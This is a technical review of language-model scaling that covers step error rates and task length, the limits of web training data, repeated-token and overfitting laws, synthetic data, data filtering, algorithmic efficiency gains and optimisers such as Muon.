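| Success rate per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps |

When mistakes are rare, H, the number of steps in a task that a model completes half the time, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles H. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes H ten times as large. Users who need more reliability have to accept shorter tasks. For example, at 99% accuracy per step, a model can complete 80% of tasks only if they have 22 steps or fewer.

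Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to make its own plan. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models they tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than the smaller ones, so a one-turn test would have missed most of the difference between them.

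### Whether the steps are independent

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that earlier mistakes don't affect later steps. The running-total experiment contradicts both assumptions. Even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant success rate would have to be roughly 95% per turn to produce that drop, well below the model's nearly perfect start.

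To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns shown to the models. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record itself reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the way it has begun, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3, handled long records well but were still less accurate when the records contained errors.

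With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of wrong answers. However, the software also removes a reasoning model's earlier reasoning from the record, which could produce the same effect.

Real work departs from the formula in other ways. A programmer's assistant can run its code, notice a mistake and fix it, so it can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 98% of the steps right in half of its tasks and never makes a mistake in the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 62% of 69-step tasks instead of the 50% the formula predicts, and its overall success rate never falls below 50%, however long the tasks are. The step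 counts in the table are therefore only illustrations, but rare mistakes matter much more in long tasks even if steps aren't exactly independent.

### A constant doubling time

Combining the formula with a scaling law gives a prediction about the pace of progress. Suppose the error rate per step falls as a power of the amount of data, D:

error rate = k / D^b

Since H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate,

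H ≈ (0.69 / k) × D^b

If the data doubles every T months, task length H doubles every T/b months. T and b are constants, so H grows exponentially. Each doubling of H requires half as many mistakes per step. Starting from 99%, for example, step accuracy rises by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth. Task length can therefore keep doubling while the gains in step accuracy shrink.

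How fast task length doubles depends on b, the exponent that sets how quickly step errors fall as training data grows. Nobody has measured b for steps in real work. If step errors fell as slowly as the data term in the published Chinchilla formula, b would be 0.28. With data doubling every eight months, task length would then double every 29 months, or every 22 months with the re-fitted exponent of 0.37. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months. Data alone would produce that rate only if b were about 1.14. Either step errors fall much more steeply than the loss, or larger models, better post-training and the ability to correct mistakes account for much of the speed.

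Nothing in the model would shorten the doubling time. Task length H rises more and more steeply as step accuracy p approaches 100%, but under a power law p approaches 100% more and more slowly, and the two effects cancel exactly. Growth would speed up each year if step accuracy instead rose by a fixed 0.2 points a year. Starting from 99%, task length would then go from 69 steps to 86, 115, 173 and 346. Progress would slow down if some mistakes were impossible to remove. With one unavoidable mistake per 1,000 steps, for example, task length could never exceed 693 steps.

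The doubling time would shorten only if data growth sped up or the exponent rose, as with the loss, or if something else, such as reasoning, reduced mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably manage four steps without writing out its working, while R1 managed more than 100. That is over four doublings from the same pretrained network, though much of the gain comes simply from writing out the steps. Like R1's gain on the ECI, a one-time jump of this kind would speed up progress only temporarily.

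## Whether the supply of training data can keep growing

The arithmetic so far assumes that developers can keep multiplying their training data indefinitely. This was nearly true for most of the past decade, because the web held far more text than anyone trained on. That surplus has shrunk because people write new text slowly and training sets now contain tens of trillions of tokens.

### Demand and supply

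Most papers on the subject cite a forecast by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which compares the text developers use with the text that exists. For a 2024 revision, the team fitted a trend to about 80 language models and found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest sets that developers had disclosed by then included 12 trillion tokens for Databricks' DBRX and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. A year later, Qwen3 used 36 trillion, 2.4 times Llama 3's total, which matches the trend, though comparing two models is a weak test. Extending the trend to October 2026 gives about 130 trillion tokens.

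*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's figures to estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, that increase in compute requires twice as much text each year.

To estimate how much text there is, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, though they thought anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion possible. The average page in Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

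250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Simulating the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of the 510 trillion tokens of web text is junk. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without harming the model much. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. With a middle value from each range, 510 × 0.2 × 4 gives about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the team's "effective stock", though only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text.

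The demand projection gives equal weight to the historical trend and to a projection from computing power. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule implies that a run with compute C should use √(20C/6) tokens. Demand reaches the stock in 2028 in the median case, and probably between 2026 and 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 2,400 times GPT-4's total. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter, as many do to get small, cheap models, the date moves forward by about a year. The size of the stock is very uncertain, but this affects the date less than it might seem because demand grows so quickly. Quadrupling the stock would delay the date by only about 19 months.

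The first version of the forecast, in 2022, predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The revision gave a later date, mainly because it counted well-filtered web pages as high-quality text and allowed for training on the same text more than once.

If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, they would reach 400 trillion in early 2028, in line with the revised forecast. At Epoch AI's other estimate of 3.7-fold a year, they would reach it in early 2027. A developer on the slower trend would have used up the 100 trillion tokens of distinct text by the middle of 2026, and would now be repeating text or drawing on sources not counted in that total.

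Villalobos and colleagues think that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, the writing is worse, and rival companies control different parts of the text. Adding all of it would delay a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. Images and video, converted into tokens, aren't plentiful enough to prevent the shortage either. Paying people to write would be even slower. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

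### What a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs short of new text can pass over the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much this helps. Their formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful for training. R* sets how quickly repeated passes lose value. The paper's fitted value for R* is about 15, so each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one.

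| Passes | Worth in fresh text (multiples of U) | Data term left, with the published β of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 69% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 59% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 52% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 47% |
| No limit | 16.0 | 46% |

Repeating training data a few times works almost as well as adding new data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. But even unlimited repetition helps no more than having 16 times as much unique text, which would cut the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data by only slightly more than half.

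The formula also doesn't account for overfitting. It assumes that the value of another pass over the data can fall to zero but never below it, whereas real models eventually memorise the training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues observed this in a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of text, and pointed out that Muennighoff's team had left most of the overfitted runs out when fitting the formula.

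Lovelace and colleagues count the repeated tokens as fully useful and then subtract the damage separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × passes)^β + P × (passes − 1) × N/U

The last term is the overfitting penalty, and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of distinct text doubles the penalty. The law was fitted to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes. A version with more constants fitted even better, and in that version each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

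The new law changes the recommended model size and number of passes over the data. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with 500 million tokens of text and a compute budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations would train a 700-million-parameter model for 10 passes. Under Muennighoff's law, the model would have 950 million parameters and train for 7 passes, and under the new law it would have 2.2 billion and train for only 3. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and measured losses of 3.02, 2.96 and 2.88 nats, respectively, so the largest model with the fewest passes performed best, at least at this scale.

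Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier team's use of Chinchilla constants fitted to other people's training runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs, where repetition can't explain the poor fit. When the constants are fitted to the team's own runs, they explain 99% of the variation and the two analyses agree.

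In the more recent *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared every repeated run with real single-pass runs instead of a fitted curve. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check this way ended up worse than a model that stopped after one pass.

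They also found that the effect of model size depends on whether the amount of text grows too. On a fixed collection, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the collection grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. Once developers can't find new text, each larger model will therefore tolerate less repetition.

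Most developers, though, would repeat only their scarce, valuable text and mix it with fresh, more ordinary text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested this in over 2,000 runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, for example by mixing a little German into a lot of English. These mixtures tolerated 15 to 20 passes over the scarce text. The fresh text keeps the model from memorising, so the well-known limit of about four passes is too strict for such mixtures.

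Filtering training data too strictly also hurts performance. When Sedova and colleagues kept only the top 1% of web documents by quality, the documents were repeated so often in training that the model's loss was 2.80 after 30 billion tokens. With documents from the top 10%, the loss was 2.33.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to reduce overfitting is weight decay, in which the optimiser shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. This makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty constant P fell by about 70%. The stronger setting gave a higher loss when the model saw the text only once, so it helps only with enough repetition. Under their law, the two settings give equal loss at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations when training on 250 million tokens.

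Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, noticed that using one setting for models of every size leads to a strange result. For 100 million tokens, Lovelace's law predicts that the best achievable loss gets worse once the compute budget passes roughly 10¹⁸ operations. That can't be a real limit, because a developer could always leave the extra compute unused. They found that the best weight decay rises with both model size and the number of passes over the data. Their reproduction of the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. By adjusting the settings and training several models instead of one, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

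In ensembling, a developer trains several models separately, from different random starting points or with the text in a different order, and averages their scores for each possible next token. This may help because a single model tends to learn only one of several useful clues in the text, while separate models learn different ones. Kim and colleagues tested ensembling with 200 million tokens. They estimated that a single model, even with tuned weight decay, could never get below a loss of 3.43, however large it was. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble with an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size.

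A single model can keep much of an ensemble's gain, which avoids having to run eight models to answer one question. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

Another approach is to change the training objective. A diffusion language model learns to restore hidden words, which the software picks at random on each pass, so the same sentence keeps providing new exercises. One pass might use "She ___ the tea into a ___", and the next "___ poured the ___ into a cup". In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. For the diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to about 100 passes, and the constant R* was around 500 instead of 15. With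 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best at 50 passes and the diffusion models at 500.

This saves text by using more compute. Earlier studies found that in single-pass training, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute to match ordinary ones. The approach can still work at a somewhat larger scale. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one after many passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. It also reports that adding noise to the ordinary model's training helped that model but didn't close the gap.

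However, the diffusion objective itself probably doesn't explain the advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that most of the benefit comes from randomly dropping tokens, and that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable regularisation (measures against overfitting). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model directly on 100 million tokens and similarly found that most of the diffusion model's advantage came from poor regularisation of the ordinary model. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the ordinary model's small lead may not be real.

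Xu and colleagues then added random hiding to ordinary next-token prediction:

loss = loss on the clean text + λ × loss on the text with some words hidden

The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. This masked-input regularisation lowered the loss in models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even when training already used strong weight decay. The gain was small, with the largest model's loss falling from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. It also requires the model to process every batch twice.

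If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, such savings would cover less than four months of growth at a factor of 1.3 and nearly two years at a factor of 5.17. The two factors can't simply be multiplied, because Xu's team measured its gain against models that already had strong weight decay. Each is also a one-time gain, so it can only postpone a shortage.

All of these tests are also much smaller than frontier training. The largest dataset Xu and colleagues used had 400 million tokens, and Qwen3's is 90,000 times as large. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their exponents at frontier scale. Compute is also an obstacle, because Kim's basic setup has 1.5 parameters for every token of text. A developer who kept that ratio with 100 trillion tokens would need 150 trillion parameters, and a single pass through the data would take 9 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 4,000 times the total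 used to train GPT-4. The factor of 5.17 assumes unlimited compute, so frontier developers would probably gain much less. The methods are more realistic for smaller collections, such as mathematical text or text in a language with few speakers. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training on mathematical web text, their ensemble did better with 4 billion tokens than the default method did with 73 billion.

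### Text written by models

Models could supply the missing text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024. That comes to about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's whole training set. There would be enough text, but it would help only if a model could learn something from it that it couldn't learn from the human text used to train the model that wrote it.

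The most cautious way to generate training data is to have a model rephrase real documents. The facts still come from people, though rephrasing adds no new ones. Like random hiding, the varied wording makes the next model less likely to memorise exact sentences. Sedova and colleagues cite work from 2024 that offers rephrased web pages as an alternative to repeating the originals, and Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding more rephrased versions kept improving predictions of ordinary web text.

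If a model writes many solutions and a program filters out the wrong ones, the remaining set is better than what the model would normally write, because the check adds information. DeepSeek's 600,000 checked reasoning answers are an example, and Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, a geometry program that learned entirely from generated problems. Mathematics, code and games have reliable checks, but history essays and medical advice mostly don't, and it isn't clear how well the method carries over to them.

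The best-known objection is model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite Shumailov and others (2023), who argued that a chain of models, each trained on the output of the last, gradually loses information about how people write. For example, suppose a phrase appears in one document in a thousand. If a perfectly accurate model writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents would never learn it, and neither would any later one. Over several generations, rare content disappears and the text grows more uniform.

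Generated text needn't ruin a model if developers keep the original human documents in the training set, where every generation of models can learn from them. Developers have no reason to delete these documents, and Villalobos and colleagues list several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and others (2024), in which mixing human and generated text reduced the damage. But these studies don't show that another trillion generated tokens are worth as much as a trillion new human ones. Some of the work Villalobos and colleagues cite found diminishing or even negative returns from repeated training on generated text. OpenAI's disappointment with Orion, which resembled its predecessors too closely after training on such text, suggests that the problem isn't confined to small experiments.

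### Making data on purpose

The AI researcher Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, argues that developers will have to produce data deliberately, with the kind of effort they now put into data centres. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy because developers could collect, almost for free, decades of writing that people had put online for their own reasons. He estimates that the useful part of it comes to about 300 trillion tokens. In his view, it lacks everything people never published, such as how an accounting department really closes its books or what an experienced technician knows about a machine. Better algorithms can extract more from a text, but they can't recover facts that aren't in it.

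He estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects the total to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. Part of his reasoning is that data matters as much as compute, so companies should spend comparable amounts on it. This step is weak because an input's price depends on its scarcity as well as its usefulness. His stronger point is that models tend to be weakest in areas where the web has little relevant material.

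Even $100 billion a year couldn't replace the web by volume. By the estimate of Villalobos and colleagues, it would pay for only a fraction of those 70 trillion typed words, and demand would more than double again the next year. Bought data has to be worth far more per token than web text. It might be, if it covers skills that hardly appear online. DePue thinks that a dataset adding a single percentage point can justify a very high price if it makes the difference between doing 99% of a job and doing all of it. (Much of the current spending goes on tasks for reinforcement learning instead of text to read.)

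The owners of the data may not share it. One reader replied to the essay that companies with valuable private records have every reason to keep them from AI developers, who could use them to sell the same expertise to those companies' competitors. The reader proposed instead a model that learns on the job inside a customer's own systems and passes nothing back to the developer.

DePue also credits targeted data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies don't publish what they train on. OpenAI and Google didn't disclose the size of the datasets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues had to guess a figure of about 13 trillion tokens from the estimated compute. A published total such as Qwen3's is only a little more informative, because it doesn't show how many of the tokens were distinct,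 how many were written by a model, or how often the developer repeated the best sources. Applying the laws for repeated data requires all three. Some laboratories may already have used most of the good public text, two years ahead of the median forecast, without anyone outside knowing.

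## Whether better data and optimisation change the scaling law

A developer who can't find enough new text can try to get more from each token by choosing better text, a better network design or a better optimiser. Such improvements have greatly reduced the computing power needed for a given result. Their effect on the pace of progress depends on whether they lower the scaling curve by a constant factor or make it steeper.

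### A lower curve or a steeper one

In the Chinchilla formula, the data term is B/D^β, with a published β of 0.28. An improvement that cuts B by 10% shrinks this term by 10% at every scale, which is as useful as multiplying the data by

(1/0.9)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.46

An improvement that raises β to 0.30 multiplies the term by D^(−0.02), so its value grows with the amount of data:

| Training tokens | Cut from a 10% lower B | Worth in data | Cut from β = 0.30 | Worth in data |
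|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 1.46 times | 34% | 4.4 times |
| 100 billion | 10% | 1.46 times | 40% | 6.1 times |
| 10 trillion | 10% | 1.46 times | 45% | 8.5 times |

The figures for β are generous because they are calculated with B held fixed, whereas a new method usually changes both constants. If a method with β = 0.30 only matched the old one at a billion tokens, it would reduce the data term by 17% at ten trillion tokens, which is equivalent to using 1.9 times as much data.

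If a developer's data double every eight months, the data term shrinks by 25% a year. A single 10% cut in B raises that rate to 33% for one year, and one such cut every year keeps it there. Progress accelerates if the cuts become more frequent. Two a year, for example, would raise the rate to 39%. Raising β to 0.30 permanently lifts the rate from 25% to 27%, but continued acceleration would require β to keep rising.

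In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the scaling law's exponent. Ord's pessimism about algorithms is based on the same pattern, but there is now evidence of at least one exception.

### The gains since 2012

Ho, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This figure is a compute-equivalent gain, meaning that the 2012 methods would need 22,000 times as much computing power to match the 2023 ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced this gain.

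They ran ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute it took to reach a fixed loss. The components included the optimiser, the way the network represents word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal signals in a stable range. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM, the main design before the transformer, to a transformer with all the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding rough published estimates for better datasets, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total to a factor of about 76 and leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

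Gundlach and colleagues then measured how the gains changed with scale. They trained networks of 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text and fitted power laws to the reducible loss. The exponent for compute was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with four components returned to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, so the improvements made since 2017 hardly steepened the curve. Setting the LSTM's law equal to the modern transformer's gives

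transformer's advantage ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093)

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage. In the experiments it grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, it reached 352 for a transformer trained with Kaplan's balance of model size and data.

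The switch from Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales, although it isn't a simple change of exponent. By Gundlach's formula, the two balances are almost equally efficient at 10²⁰ operations, because Kaplan's recommended model size is close to optimal at that scale. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, switching to Chinchilla's balance has the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

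Together with a factor of 2.6 from improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale, these two changes give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a log scale, or a little over 10 of its 11.7 doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The gap may come from better data, small innovations that nobody tested, or errors in the exponents.

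Those errors could be large, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The biggest transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a factor of tens of thousands in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve.

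### Progress measured against an old baseline

If an innovation becomes more valuable with scale, rising compute can look like a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, with two older designs. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the same models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The advantage over LSTMs can keep growing as compute increases, without any new inventions.

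Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what would happen if compute stopped growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did, with a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. At fixed compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers.

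Mixture-of-experts designs may be another exception to constant gains. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the advantage grew with compute, but their estimates of its size differ, so it would be premature to use a particular exponent in a forecast.

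If compute grew more slowly, this kind of algorithmic progress would probably slow too. But according to Forethought, larger runs may reveal methods that show little benefit in small experiments. Past gains at one level of compute are therefore a weak guide to the gains researchers will find at a higher one.

### Data improvements against model improvements

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared datasets experimentally, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do. They took a publicly documented training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered the network design, optimiser and training settings. The data ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection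 filtered by predicting which documents will improve a model.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were mostly independent. A formula that adds a data effect to a recipe effect explained nearly 90% of the variation in scores, so the newer datasets were useful even without the newer models.

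The studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Gundlach's conclusion that a network design produced most of the gain. Gundlach's baseline is an LSTM, whereas Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change that Gundlach found. Gundlach's largest figures also come from extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, where the difference in exponents has a larger effect.

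The studies also used different measures of performance. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed text collection, while Patel and Han changed the training text and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Benchmark scores are a sensible way to compare datasets, but they give an advantage to filters that favour the kind of text the benchmarks test. A dataset can therefore raise these scores a lot without lowering the loss much on ordinary web pages.

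Patel and Han doubt that their ratio applies to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text wastes a larger share of it, while a large model may learn something useful even from mediocre pages. They also think that compute savings understate what model research achieved, because much of it made large runs possible. For example, better normalisation keeps training stable, and more efficient attention calculations reduce the memory it needs. A test that stops at 10¹⁹ operations can't fully measure the benefit of solving problems that appear only in much larger runs.

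### Choosing better text

The most optimistic result on data selection comes from Sorscher and others (2022). According to Gundlach and colleagues, they found that with the right rule for discarding examples, error can fall exponentially with the amount of data instead of as a power law. Each halving of the error would then require adding the same amount of data, whereas Chinchilla's data term requires multiplying the data by roughly twelve each time.

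Language-model datasets have so far produced smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. The team that ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, DCLM-Baseline.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, tested BETR, a method that selects documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. BETR converts benchmark training questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into numerical representations, then scores each document by how closely it resembles a benchmark question. It trains a small classifier to predict these scores for the whole collection and, by default, keeps the top 10% of the text. The researchers trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²²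 operations. To match the benchmark performance of models trained on BETR's selection, models needed 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered text.

Test scores improve partly because the selected text resembles the test. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions and removed web text that overlapped with the test questions. They also tried using 39 other benchmarks to select text, and the resulting models still matched or beat models trained on the older datasets on the original ten benchmarks. But when they selected text using the original ten, the models lost some of their broader abilities.

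Across all the scales tested, BETR's advantage over the best existing datasets stayed between 1.8 and 2.8 times, which is closer to a constant shift than to a large change in the scaling law's exponent. The best filter became less strict with scale, going from keeping the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30% at 10²³. A developer who kept using the strict filter at larger scales would gradually lose the advantage.

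Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) test an extreme case of this trend in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models on each version for many lengths of time and measured loss on three separate text collections. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version. The unfiltered sample contained nearly 50 times as much text as the most strictly filtered version, so the larger models gained more from quantity than they lost in quality.

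Large models even benefited from additional documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, though small models couldn't make use of them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that such a document still contains some information, because "France" and "Paris" appear together even if the sentence makes no sense.

The result applies to developers with plenty of compute but little text, and few developers who can use the whole web are in that position. For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could overtake RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version, at around 10³⁰ operations, some 48,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. At much lower levels of compute, a looser filter may work better than either a strict filter or none. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that training once on unfiltered text beat repeating strictly filtered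 text, and concluded that an intermediate filter would probably do better than both.

Filtering training data can lower the loss of small runs but flatten the scaling curve for large ones, whereas acceleration would require a steeper curve. Developers can keep much of the gain by loosening the filter as they scale up, but the available tests don't show that data selection makes the scaling law steeper for language models.

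### Muon and other optimisers

Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent between Adam and plain gradient descent, but they tested no newer optimisers. The usual baseline is now AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately from the gradient step. Both calculate a separate step size for each parameter. Muon instead evens out the update to a whole matrix of parameters, so the matrix changes about equally in every direction, including those with a weak gradient.

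Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned each optimiser separately, because a fair comparison depends heavily on the settings. Correcting just the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those claimed for rival optimisers. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as well-tuned AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as efficient for the largest.

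If that decline continued, Muon would make little difference to a frontier run. Other studies found no such decline. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute and that the saving grew slightly with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage lasts if researchers adjust the settings correctly as the model grows. Tuning could explain the disagreement, since researchers will overestimate Muon's advantage if they tune AdamW badly and underestimate it if they tune Muon badly.

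The most direct comparison of exponents found almost no difference between optimisers. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted loss against compute for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and found an exponent of about 0.05 for all three. To reach a loss near the bottom of the tested range, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. Because the exponent is so small, Muon's saving corresponds to a loss only about 2% lower at equal compute.

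Estimates of the exponent are often unreliable when each optimiser is fitted separately. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250 training runs with five optimisers and fits a Chinchilla law to each optimiser. The data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, but B, the constant in the data term, was also about ten times as large for AdamW. Over the limited range of the experiments, a higher exponent and a larger constant can cancel out, and leaving out a single run can shift both. The lower exponent therefore may not mean that Muon gains much less from additional text.

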